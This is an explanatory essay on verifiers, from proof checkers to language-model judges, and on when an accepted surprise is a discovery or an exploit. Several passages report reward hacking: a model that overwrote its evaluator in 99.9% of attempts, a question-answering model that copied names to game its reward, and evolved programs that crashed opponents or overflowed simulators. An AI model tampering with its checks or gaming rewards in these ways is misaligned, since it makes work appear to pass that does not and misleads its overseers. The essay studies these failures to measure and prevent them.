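# How exact is the verifier? From proof checkers to learned judges, and when a surprising result is a discovery or an exploit

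## What a verifier is, and what soundness and completeness measure

A verifier is any procedure that takes a candidate answer and accepts it, rejects it or gives it a score. Examples include a program that checks mathematical proofs, the rules of chess when a referee applies them to a finished game, the tests engineers run on new software, and a language model that grades essays. An optimizer is any process that searches for candidates that a verifier accepts. It may draw thousands of answers from a language model and keep the ones that pass, evolve programs over many generations, or train a model by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. People act as optimizers too, for instance when a research group repeatedly adjusts its system to climb a public leaderboard.

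Such searches sometimes end with the verifier accepting a candidate that the designers did not expect to exist. The candidate is a discovery if it does what the designers wanted, and an exploit if they would reject it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, counts FunSearch among the clearest cases of discovery. In FunSearch, a language model proposes programs and an executable evaluator filters them, and the results have included real mathematical advances. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an exploit that Sun and Kazakov found in a model that answers questions by querying a database of linked facts. The reward went up when retrieved names appeared in the answer, so the model could raise its reward by making one query, copying a name and stopping.

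When a verifier accepts a surprising result, a discovery and an exploit look alike. Until someone examines the result individually, any presumption about which it is must therefore rest on the properties of the verifier.

### One task, three verifiers

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of whole numbers. The intended criterion is what this person wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here, the program should stop on every list and return the same numbers in ascending order. The specification is the written or coded criterion that the verifier is meant to check. Three verifiers could judge a program. A proof checker takes the program and a formal proof that it meets the specification, and checks each step of the proof. A set of ten tests runs the program on ten lists and compares the outputs with the right answers. A human reader looks over the code and forms an impression.

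A verifier is sound if it accepts no wrong candidate, and each false acceptance is a failure of soundness. The ten tests are unsound, because a program can pass them by storing the ten test lists with their answers and returning an empty list for everything else. A verifier is complete if it rejects no right candidate, and each false rejection is a failure of completeness. The tests are complete as long as their ten expected answers are correct, because a program that sorts every list will sort these ten. The proof checker is sound but incomplete, because it accepts no wrong program but rejects a correct one whose author could not supply a proof. The reader is neither sound nor complete, accepting a familiar-looking routine that loses the last number of some lists and rejecting a correct one written in an odd style.

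Two rates measure this. The false acceptance rate, f, is the probability that the verifier accepts a candidate given that the candidate is wrong. The true acceptance rate, τ, is the probability that it accepts a candidate given that the candidate is right, so 1 − τ is the rate of false rejection. As an invented example, suppose the tests, a reader and the proof checker each check the same 100 wrong and 100 right programs. If the tests accept 8 wrong programs and all the right ones, they have f = 0.08 and τ = 1. If the reader accepts 20 wrong programs and 85 right ones, the reader has f = 0.20 and τ = 0.85. If the proof checker accepts no wrong programs and only the 30 right ones that came with a finished proof, it has f = 0 and τ = 0.30. An exact verifier would have f = 0 and τ = 1 for its specification.

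Researchers measure f and τ on real verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in language model training, reports figures for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker that compares final answers accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones (f = 0, τ ≈ 0.90). A language model in the same role accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones (f ≈ 0.34, τ ≈ 0.84).

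Any measured false acceptance rate f is an average over the wrong candidates the verifier happened to receive. A hundred students' failed sorting programs may include none that passes the verifier by looking up stored answers, and f then looks small. An optimizer that finds such a program can submit it every time, so f for that optimizer is close to 1. A reachable false acceptance is one that the optimizer can find and then reproduce at will.

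### Sound and complete for which property?

A verifier is sound or complete only with respect to a particular property. For example, checkers for Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, decide the property "this text is a proof of statement S" almost perfectly. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of these checkers, runs each one on 97 invalid proofs that it must reject and 150 valid proofs that it must accept. Lean's official checker gets all of them right. Some independent checkers wrongly accept a few invalid proofs, and others decline a test or run out of time. The Arena ranks checkers by wrong acceptances first and wrong rejections second, which gives soundness priority over completeness.

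When the property is "S is true", rejecting a text shows only that the text is not a proof of S, and S may still be true. Goldreich (2008) points out in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, a primer on the theory, that some sets of true statements have no reasonable proof system, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Turing's theorem on the halting problem. Turing's result also applies to the sorting task. Suppose a program runs an arbitrary computation, discards the result, and then runs a correct sorting program. It sorts exactly when that computation halts. A procedure that could decide whether any given program sorts could therefore decide whether any computation halts, and Turing proved that no procedure can. Many other true statements have proofs that nobody has found or that are too long to write down, so in practice a verifier cannot confirm them either.

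Whether a simpler checker is exact also depends on the property it is meant to check. The answers 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number but different strings of characters, so a checker that compares strings is exact for "same characters" and incomplete for "same number". *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) therefore advises anyone who calls an answer correct to state the version of the verifier, how it extracts the answer, and its known failures.

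### The two words in logic and in interactive proofs

The paired terms soundness and completeness come from logic. A system of deduction is sound if no derivation leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and complete if it supplies a derivation for every valid argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* sums up the combination as "all and only valid arguments are derivable". Zach's *Completeness Before Post* (1999) traces the modern form of the pair to Paul Bernays, David Hilbert's assistant in Göttingen. Hilbert's lecture notes of 1917–18 had called a system complete if adding any underivable formula makes it contradictory. In his 1918 thesis, Bernays separated the formulas that the rules can prove from those that are true under every interpretation, and showed for propositional logic that "every provable formula is a valid formula and conversely". He published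 only parts of the thesis, years later, so the credit usually went to Emil Post, who proved the result independently in 1920.

Computer scientists gave soundness and completeness a probabilistic form in the 1980s. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defined a proof as a conversation between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier that has limited time and may toss coins. If the statement is true, the verifier must accept with probability close to 1. If it is false, the verifier must accept with probability close to 0, whatever the prover does. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) calls these the completeness and soundness conditions, and the small probabilities of failure are the completeness error and the soundness error. The soundness error is a maximum over all provers,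 whereas f is an average over the inputs the verifier received.

A protocol in the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues shows how a verifier can keep that maximum low. The prover claims that a number y is not a square in arithmetic modulo x. The verifier tosses a coin in secret, picks a random z, and sends z² or y·z² depending on the toss. If the claim is true, z² is a square and y·z² is not, so a strong enough prover can tell which one it received. If the claim is false, y·z² is also a square, the two messages look the same, and the prover can only guess which one it received. The chance of guessing correctly in all n rounds is 2⁻ⁿ.

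Repetition helps here because each round uses new coin tosses that the prover cannot predict. Goldreich adds that if a verifier tosses no coins, the prover can predict every question and prepare all the answers in advance. The ten fixed sorting tests are just as predictable. Running them a hundred times gives the same verdict each time and leaves f unchanged, while ten new lists, drawn at random after the program is submitted, would almost certainly catch the stored table.

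Eliminating false acceptances is also harder than eliminating false rejections. Furer, Goldreich and colleagues (1989) proved in *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* that anything with an interactive proof has one that never rejects a true statement. If the verifier must never accept a false statement, interactive proofs exist only for the class NP, the statements with short written proofs that a computer can check quickly without randomness. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) reports a similar difficulty when a system has to learn how to verify chains of reasoning. Given a finite set H of possible verifiers, a learner that may err both ways makes on the order of log |H| mistakes, but for some sets a learner that must never accept a wrong chain can make |H| − 1. With a thousand possible verifiers, that is roughly ten mistakes against 999.

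None of these guarantees holds when the verifier is a language model. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested such conversations between language models and found that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the answers the verifying model accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected. The paper attributes this to a lack of subject knowledge.

### Three places where an acceptance can go wrong

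If a verifier accepts a useless sorting program, the fault may lie in the specification, in the checker, or in how well the checker is separated from the program. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* makes much the same division for reinforcement learning, and calls the three parts specification adequacy, execution reliability and verifier integrity.

If the specification is "the output is in ascending order", a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof checker will correctly accept the proof. The difference between the specification and the intended criterion is the specification gap, and even a flawless checker does not close it. The gap matters more when a language model writes the specification as well as the answer. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that in one scheme for checking a model's reasoning in Lean, the checker examines the proofs, but the model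 itself declares the statements they prove and the list of cases they cover. The same paper describes a verifier that got all 42 of its unit cases right but failed in use because the model under examination had given it the wrong subproblems.

A checker can also misapply a correct specification. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of widely used answer checkers, found that reliability differed by 41 percentage points between implementations, mostly because of how they treat blank spaces. It also found at least one false acceptance that depends only on the size of the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe one such checker, which accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in ten thousand, which is sensible for measurements but wrong for whole numbers, would produce this error.

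Finally, the optimizer may tamper with the checking machinery. A sorting program that can write to the disk can replace the file of expected outputs with its own output, which makes the verdict worthless even though the specification and the checker are both correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a small model being trained on programming problems could overwrite its evaluator. By the end, it tampered with the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

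The boundary between the specification and the checker depends partly on what we choose to call the specification. Calling the ten tests the specification makes the checker exact but leaves an enormous specification gap, while keeping "sorts every list" as the specification makes the checker unsound. The stored table passes either way. The second choice is more useful because it keeps the target fixed while the tests improve.

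### The kinds of verifier, in order

The table orders verifiers from those that seldom accept a wrong candidate to those that often do. Its last column lists each verifier's trusted base, the software and assumptions that must be correct for an acceptance to mean what it appears to mean.

| Kind of verifier | What it checks | On how many inputs | Typical direction of error | What one has to trust |
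|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers | Whether a text proves a formal statement | Every input that the statement covers | False rejection: right candidates without a proof | The checker's core program and the axioms; also that the statement matches the intention |
| Game rules | Whether the moves are legal and who won | The one game played | Almost none about that game; little evidence about other opponents | The code that applies the rules and counts the score |
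| Equivalence solvers | Whether two programs can ever give different outputs | Every input within the solver's model | False rejection: no verdict before time runs out | The solver and its model of the machine |
| Unit tests | Outputs on chosen inputs | A handful to thousands | False acceptance | The expected outputs, the choice of inputs and the program that runs the tests |
| Sampled benchmarks | Average score on a set of questions | Hundreds or thousands | False acceptance, more so with reuse | The answer key, the scoring script and the independence of the questions from training |
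| Reward models and language-model judges | Resemblance to answers that people or models preferred | The one answer at hand | Mostly false acceptance | The training data, the judge's competence and its instructions |

This order is a first approximation. Ding and colleagues give a similar one, with sound formal verifiers at the top, then executable tests and physical experiments, then learned verifiers, whose soundness has to be measured, and human judgment and a model's own opinion near the bottom. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead ranks verifiers by "reliability" and labels compilers, type checkers and unit tests all as deterministic. A deterministic verifier can still be unsound. The ten sorting tests, for example, are deterministic and pass the stored table every time.

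The typical direction of error also has exceptions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction depends more on what a checker examines and who built it than on its family. In one study, language models wrote replacement tests for coding tasks, and 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution. One reward model for mathematics accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

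Human judgment is the hardest to place in the table. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, finds that formal and rule-based verifiers give the strongest guarantees, but only where the formal condition represents the task. It treats human verdicts as the most direct reference to what the task is for. A person watching a robot fold a shirt can miss a mistake, but is unlikely to accept a crumpled shirt as folded, as a formula that left out the sleeves might. *Veritas* (2026) makes the related point that tests, model judges and human reviewers each fail in a different way when checking AI agents. So a verifier can rank high in the table for how well it matches its own specification and still be further from the intended criterion than one several rows down.

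## When an accepted surprise counts as a discovery or an exploit

A surprise is an accepted result that the designers did not expect. Whether a person should presume it is a discovery or an exploit, before examining it individually, depends on the verifier's error rates and on how plausible the result was before anyone checked it.

Researchers in digital evolution have met many such surprises. They breed programs, simulated creatures or robot controllers in a computer by copying candidates with random changes and favouring those that score well on a fitness function, which serves as the verifier. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published 32 first-hand accounts of surprises. They define a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and stress that it is subjective to the experimenter. Because they picked the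 best stories from 90 submissions, the proportion of discoveries among them is weak evidence of how often surprises are discoveries. They judge that the most common surprise in their field is probably researchers finding that they selected for something other than what they intended.

### Three cases from digital evolution

The clearest discovery in the collection first looked like an exploit. Babak Hodjat was testing a computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a set of rules must learn which of several input signals to pass on. The search produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules. The experimenters suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, so they tested one of these solutions on every possible case, and it got all of them right. It relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules, which let it work with fewer of them. This was a discovery because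 the intended criterion was correct output in every case. It would have been an exploit if Hodjat had wanted rules that work in any order.

The clearest exploit comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move very far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The tournament scored these wins correctly under its rules. The fault lay entirely in the specification gap, because the students were supposed to write programs that play well but the rules counted a win by crash as much as five in a row.

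An unwanted result is harder to classify when the designer later finds a use for it. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They worked by creating a force too large for the simulator to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle. Feldt wanted gentle landings, so the controllers were exploits. But the episode led him to propose using evolution to test software, where the same controllers count as successes because the aim is to find whatever makes a program fail.

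The definitions are usable only if we judge a surprise by the criterion the designers held before they saw it, and treat any later criterion as a new task. Otherwise the designers could turn any exploit into a discovery by saying they had wanted it.

This rule is harder to apply when nobody is sure what the original criterion was. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open mathematical problems, some of them loosely worded. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, notes that the source for problem 728 omitted two conditions. The literal statement is trivial without them, and the collection now includes them. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the wording was vague and Erdős's meaning unclear when an AI system solved the problem. Adding the conditions was an attempt to recover what Erdős wanted, whereas Feldt found a new use for his controllers.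 A proof of the repaired statement would be a discovery, while a proof of the trivial wording would be an exploit.

The same optimizer can produce both discoveries and exploits. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In this system, a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them. It improved on the best known solutions to several of the problems, but it also produced what the researchers call a "cheating phenomenon", for example when the evaluator checked a condition that must hold everywhere, such as positivity, only at separate points. DeepMind (2020) makes the same observation about agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their ingenuity yields undesirable gaming if the specification is faulty, but a correct specification allows welcome novelties such as Move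 37, which surprised Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol.

### The probability that an accepted candidate is right

Let p be the probability that a candidate is right before the verifier checks it. Among N candidates, pN are right, and the verifier accepts τpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and the verifier accepts f(1 − p)N of those. The share of accepted candidates that are right is therefore

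P(right, given accepted) = τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

This is Bayes' rule, which *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) writes in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that the candidate is right, p/(1 − p), by τ/f. A verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05 multiplies any candidate's odds by 18.

More sampling does not change this share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) considers a system that draws n independent candidates for one task and submits one of the accepted ones at random. The verifier accepts any one candidate with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), and the system submits a right answer with probability (τp/s)(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ). As n grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the probability of submitting a right answer approaches the precision ceiling τp/s, which is the formula above.

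The better presumption is discovery when accepted candidates are more often right than wrong, that is, when τp is greater than f(1 − p). The two are equal at the break-even false acceptance rate

f* = τp / (1 − p).

If f is below f*, discovery is the better presumption, and if f is above f*, exploit is the better presumption. When p is small, f* is roughly τp, so presuming discovery requires the verifier to accept wrong candidates at a lower rate than the search produces right ones that pass.

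As an invented example, suppose that one candidate in a thousand is right (p = 0.001) and that each of three verifiers accepts 90% of right candidates (τ = 0.9). The break-even rate is 0.0009/0.999, or about 0.0009. The table shows the expected results for a million candidates, of which 1,000 are right.

| Verifier | f | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Chance that an accepted candidate is right |
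|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.05 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Tests | 0.001 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| Proof checker | 0.000001 | 900 | 1 | 99.9% |

The judge rejects 95% of wrong candidates, but a result it accepts is still almost certainly an exploit. The tests narrowly miss the break-even rate. If the task is easier and three candidates in ten are right, the same judge accepts 270,000 right candidates and 35,000 wrong ones, so an accepted candidate is right 88.5% of the time. The break-even rate rises to 0.39, and the judge is now good enough. The more surprising a result is, the sounder the verifier must be before anyone should presume it is a discovery.

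In one case, a language-model verifier accepted many answers that were not discoveries. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team ran an AI agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The agent's own verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem as intended, and the other 50 were valid arguments about a misread or badly stated problem. For eight of the 13, the literature already contained a solution.

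By the intended criterion, the verifier accepted 187 wrong answers and 13 right ones. The ratio of wrong to right acceptances equals f/f*, so the false acceptance rate f was about 14 times the break-even rate f*. Even if any technically correct answer counts as right, f was more than twice f*.

Results with a proof checker have been better. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, describes an earlier project in which an AI system resolved 44 such conjectures. Human reviewers checked all 44 and found no mismatch between a formal statement and its conjecture. The problems differed from those of Feng and colleagues, so the comparison is rough.

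### The argument and the objections to it

The argument for presuming that a surprise is an exploit, unless the verifier is sound enough, assumes among other things that the surprise either meets the intended criterion or does not. Vague criteria leave some results in between, such as the 12 answers that the mathematicians in the Erdős study marked as ambiguous. In such cases, someone has to settle the criterion before any probability means much.

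The argument also assumes that a surprising result had a low p. Many people will object that nobody knows p. Surprise is a poor guide to it, because experts sometimes overlook easy solutions. In one of the stories collected by Lehman and colleagues, a team searched for the fastest ways for a six-legged robot to walk with each foot on the ground for a given fraction of the time. They thought the robot couldn't walk without its feet ever touching the ground. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. If the team had taken "impossible" literally and set p to 0, no verifier could have convinced them otherwise.

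Past successes are not a reliable guide to p either. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the community's list of AI results on Erdős problems as an observational register of heterogeneous activity, and such a register does not count failed attempts.

Often, though, a rough idea of p is enough. Solving the break-even condition for p gives f/(τ + f), which is 0.053 for the judge in the example, so anyone relying on that judge only has to decide whether more or fewer than one candidate in 19 would have been right. When the search has made many attempts, the verifier's acceptance rate s also helps. The share of accepted candidates that are wrong is f(1 − p)/s, which is at most f/s. If tests with f = 0.001 accept one candidate in a hundred, at most a tenth of the accepted ones are wrong, whatever p is. If they accept only one in a thousand, the bound is useless because all the accepted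 ones could be wrong.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in math problems for training language models. The more attempts a problem needed before an answer passed, the larger the share of passing answers that human experts found wrong when they regraded them.

The dependence on p has also led to a dispute about scientific research. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that the chance that a finding is true depends on the ratio of true to false relationships that a field investigates and on the power and bias of its studies. Power, the probability of detecting a real effect, corresponds to τ. Goodman and Greenland (2007) replied that his proof was partly circular, because his model allowed even the best studies to provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) answered that in his examples the credibility of a finding ranged from 0.1%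 to 85% depending on the type of study. The objection also applies here, because the formula only gives the result for particular values of p, τ and f, and the values in the example are invented. It therefore cannot establish that most surprises are exploits.

A more optimistic objection is that strong optimizers raise p. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) reports that the result went against the prevailing expectation, and that mathematicians including Timothy Gowers then posted a shorter version that people had verified. As models produce more such results, p should be set higher for the next one, and a weaker verifier is then enough under the formula.

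But f can also rise. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar confirmed an earlier finding that more accurate models also have a higher rate of wrong programs that pass the tests. If p rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and f also rises tenfold, the chance that an accepted candidate is right barely changes.

The search can also push f above the rate measured on ordinary mistakes, as the next section explains. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) argues that f must be measured on the generator's own errors. It cites a study of 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source.

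Adding more checks of the same kind helps less than one would expect, because errors that pass one check tend to pass the next. In Han's example, half of the candidates are right and each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones. A candidate that passed five checks would be right 99.8% of the time if the checks were independent, but 95.3% of the time if they were moderately correlated. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight language-model judges.

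The same caution applies to proof checkers, because f has to include wrong candidates that pass because the criterion was misstated, as well as those that pass because the checker failed. Suppose one wrong candidate in a thousand passes because the formal statement does not match what the designers meant. The proof checker in the example then has f = 0.001 in practice, and the chance that a surprise is a discovery falls from 99.9% to 47%. *OEIS Open* warns that misstated conjectures are probably easier to resolve than correctly stated ones, so they are likely to be overrepresented among the successes.

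The last premise is that one should presume whichever verdict is more probable. This is reasonable if both mistakes are equally bad, but often they are not. If treating an exploit as a discovery is k times as bad as the reverse, discovery is the better presumption only if f is below f*/k. With k = 10, the verifier in the example needs a false acceptance rate below 0.00009, a standard that might suit software that controls a braking system. In a search for new drug candidates, where a laboratory will test each one anyway, missing a discovery may be the worse mistake. Even so, it would have to be about 56 times as bad as accepting a false one to justify presuming a discovery when the judge has f = 0.05.

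The effort needed to check a result more closely also matters. Hodjat's team could run their multiplexer on every case, so their wrong presumption did little harm. For the Erdős problems, the longest and hardest part of the work was finding out whether an answer was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. The mathematicians went through about 15 gradable answers for each one that addressed the intended problem.

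## Why optimization concentrates on false acceptances

An optimizer can raise the share of false acceptances among its results in two ways. Repeated sampling draws candidates until the verifier accepts one, and on a hard problem the first accepted candidate is usually wrong. Training also changes the candidates, because each update makes accepted behaviour more frequent. If a model can reliably produce an output that the verifier wrongly accepts, training can make such outputs common even if they were rare at first.

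### Repeated sampling

By the formula of Iyengar given earlier, a system that draws N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random is right with probability

S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here a = τp, s = a + f(1 − p), and a/s is the precision ceiling.

Suppose that 2% of a model's answers to a problem are right (p = 0.02), and that the verifier accepts 90% of right answers (τ = 0.9) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). Then a = 0.018, s = 0.067 and the ceiling is 27%.

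| Samples | Chance that a right answer exists | Chance that the verifier accepts something | Chance that the submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% | 13% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.9% | 27% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 27% |

After 100 samples, at least one is right 87% of the time, but the submitted answer is right only 27% of the time. Another 900 samples raise the submitted answer's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Halving the false acceptance rate f, by contrast, raises the ceiling on that accuracy to 42%, and a 90% ceiling requires f to be about 0.002.

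The harm from false acceptances can grow with the number of samples. Iyengar proves that success after N samples is at most N × f lower than it would be with a verifier that has the same τ and no false acceptances. With f = 0.05, this bound is useless from 20 samples on. With f at one in a million, false acceptances reduce success after a thousand samples by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so a long search against a very sound verifier can be almost as good as a search against an exact one.

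Real problems also differ in difficulty, which makes late acceptances more likely to be wrong than early ones. Suppose the same verifier checks answers to an easy problem, where half of the model's answers are right, and a hard one, where one in a thousand is. It will probably accept an answer to the easy problem within the first two or three samples, and that answer will be right 95% of the time. After 100 samples it will almost certainly have accepted an answer to the hard problem too, but that answer will be wrong 98% of the time. If a wrong submission loses as many points as a right one gains, the best policy is to stop after four samples, and continuing to 100 loses more points than it gains.

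### The first experiments on resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Many researchers hoped at the time that a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its program passed the tests. The team used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises with a few tests each. For each model, they sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise, using the original tests as the verifier. They then checked whether the accepted programs were correct by running them on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same exercises.

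Weaker models had a larger share of their accepted programs fail the added tests. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, so no amount of resampling could raise their accuracy to GPT-4o's.

The team then penalized wrong submissions. A right program earned 1 point, and a wrong one that passed lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points depending on the setting. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below 10, because the exercises that needed many attempts were harder, and accepted programs for them were more likely to be wrong. When a wrong program lost more points than a right one earned, the best number of attempts for some weak models was zero.

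f also rises with a model's ability. On the same data, Iyengar measured 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are subtler and a larger share of them pass. Its ceiling can still be higher, because the ceiling also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that the tests accept every right program, and that a weak model is right 10% of the time with f = 0.015 and a strong one 87% of the time with f = 0.31. The ceilings are then 88% for the weak model and 96% for the strong one, although the tests catch a much smaller share of the strong model's errors.

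### Stricter thresholds and more votes

An obvious way to lower f is to be stricter. Many verifiers give a score, and a system can demand a higher one. Each threshold has its own f and τ, and plotting τ against f for all thresholds gives the verifier's ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic"). Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a single question the accuracy of resampling depends only on p and this curve. They study rejection sampling, which draws answers until one scores above a threshold, and best-of-N, which draws N answers and submits the one with the highest score. With unlimited sampling, both usually approach the same accuracy,

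mp / (mp + 1 − p),

where m is the slope of the ROC curve at its origin, that is, the ratio τ/f at the very strictest thresholds.

In the earlier example, τ/f is 18. If stricter thresholds do not improve this ratio, the limit is again 27%. Reaching 90% would require m to be about 441. The one exception is when some right answers score higher than every wrong answer, which makes the limit 100%.

But if the very highest scores go to wrong answers, accuracy eventually falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain one. Researchers have seen this kind of over-optimization with learned reward models, which a later section covers.

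A verifier's accuracy with ten candidates per problem is a poor guide to how it will behave with ten thousand. Dorner and colleagues prove that, unless one knows something about the shape of the ROC curve, any accuracy observed with a few samples is compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. In one of their experiments, a small model answered GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and two other models, one eight times the size of the other, scored its answers. The two verifiers gave the same accuracy with few samples, and a gap appeared only with more.

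Adding more judges doesn't reliably help either, because a majority vote amplifies whichever verdict most judges tend to give. If each of nine independent judges accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.3, the majority accepts it about 10% of the time. At 0.6, the majority accepts it 73% of the time. According to Iyengar, extra votes lower the precision ceiling exactly when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

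Language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500. Going from one vote to nine raised their acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average loss was tiny, and overall success moved by no more than 0.3 percentage points in either direction. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same increase in votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added up to 4.8 points of success. Knowing whether more votes help therefore requires measuring how the judges' errors are distributed.

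### How training multiplies what the verifier accepts

Resampling leaves the model unchanged, so the mix of candidates reaching the verifier stays the same, but reinforcement learning changes the mix. A simple example shows how fast. Suppose a language model answers each question either honestly or with an exploit, and training updates the probabilities of these two behaviours by a rule called exponential weights. Each update multiplies the probability of a behaviour by e^(ηr), where r is its average reward and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

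Suppose the exploit starts at 0.1% of attempts and the verifier always accepts it (r = 1), while honest attempts succeed 30% of the time (r = 0.3). With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^(0.1 × 0.7), or about 1.07. The odds start at 1 to 999 and become even after ln(999)/0.07 ≈ 99 updates. After 198 updates, the exploit makes up 99.9% of attempts. The verifier then accepts nearly everything, but the share of right answers has fallen from 30% to 0.03%.

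In this model, an exploit can take over even if it starts out very rare. One that starts at one attempt in a million makes up half of all attempts after 198 updates, only twice the original 99. The honest success rate matters more. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, the exploit needs 691 updates instead of 99. If the verifier accepts the exploit only a quarter of the time, less often than it accepts honest attempts, the exploit dies out.

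Real training differs because it uses only the answers it samples. With 256 answers per update, an exploit with a probability of one in a million is sampled about once every 3,900 updates, so a training run of normal length will probably never sample it.

The model also assumes that the same exploit works on many questions. If false acceptances are instead accidents, where a particular wrong answer happens to pass on a particular question, then all accepted answers earn the same reward, right or wrong. They grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays fixed. The rejected answers disappear, and the share of right answers settles at a/s, the precision ceiling. Dorner and colleagues prove a matching result for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy approaches what rejection sampling would produce.

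Training on accidental false acceptances ends at roughly the accuracy that endless resampling would reach. A reachable false acceptance can take the model far below that, because the model can produce an exploit at will but not a correct answer.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

Some errors give a model nothing to repeat. A verifier that flips its verdict at random makes errors that do not depend on the content of the answer, so no behaviour can trigger them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training with such a verifier under GRPO, a widely used method that draws several answers to the same question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. A right answer earns τ on average and a wrong one earns f. Only the difference between them, J = τ − f, tells the method which way to move. Their equation for the probability p of a right answer is

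dp/dt = η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p rises towards 1, and noise only makes it rise more slowly. If J is zero, training has no direction. If J is negative, p falls to 0. A model that never produces a right answer (p = 0) stays there, because there is nothing to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model on Python problems while flipping the verdicts at random. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards were flipped for 40% of its training questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%.

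The prediction that noise affects only speed assumes unlimited training, but actual runs stop. In the experiments by Rad and colleagues, the model reached 20.8% with correct verdicts. With noisy verdicts, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, although J was 0.3 in both cases. Some models are also much less tolerant of noise than others. Gupta and Joshi cite one that collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, which still leaves J at 0.4.

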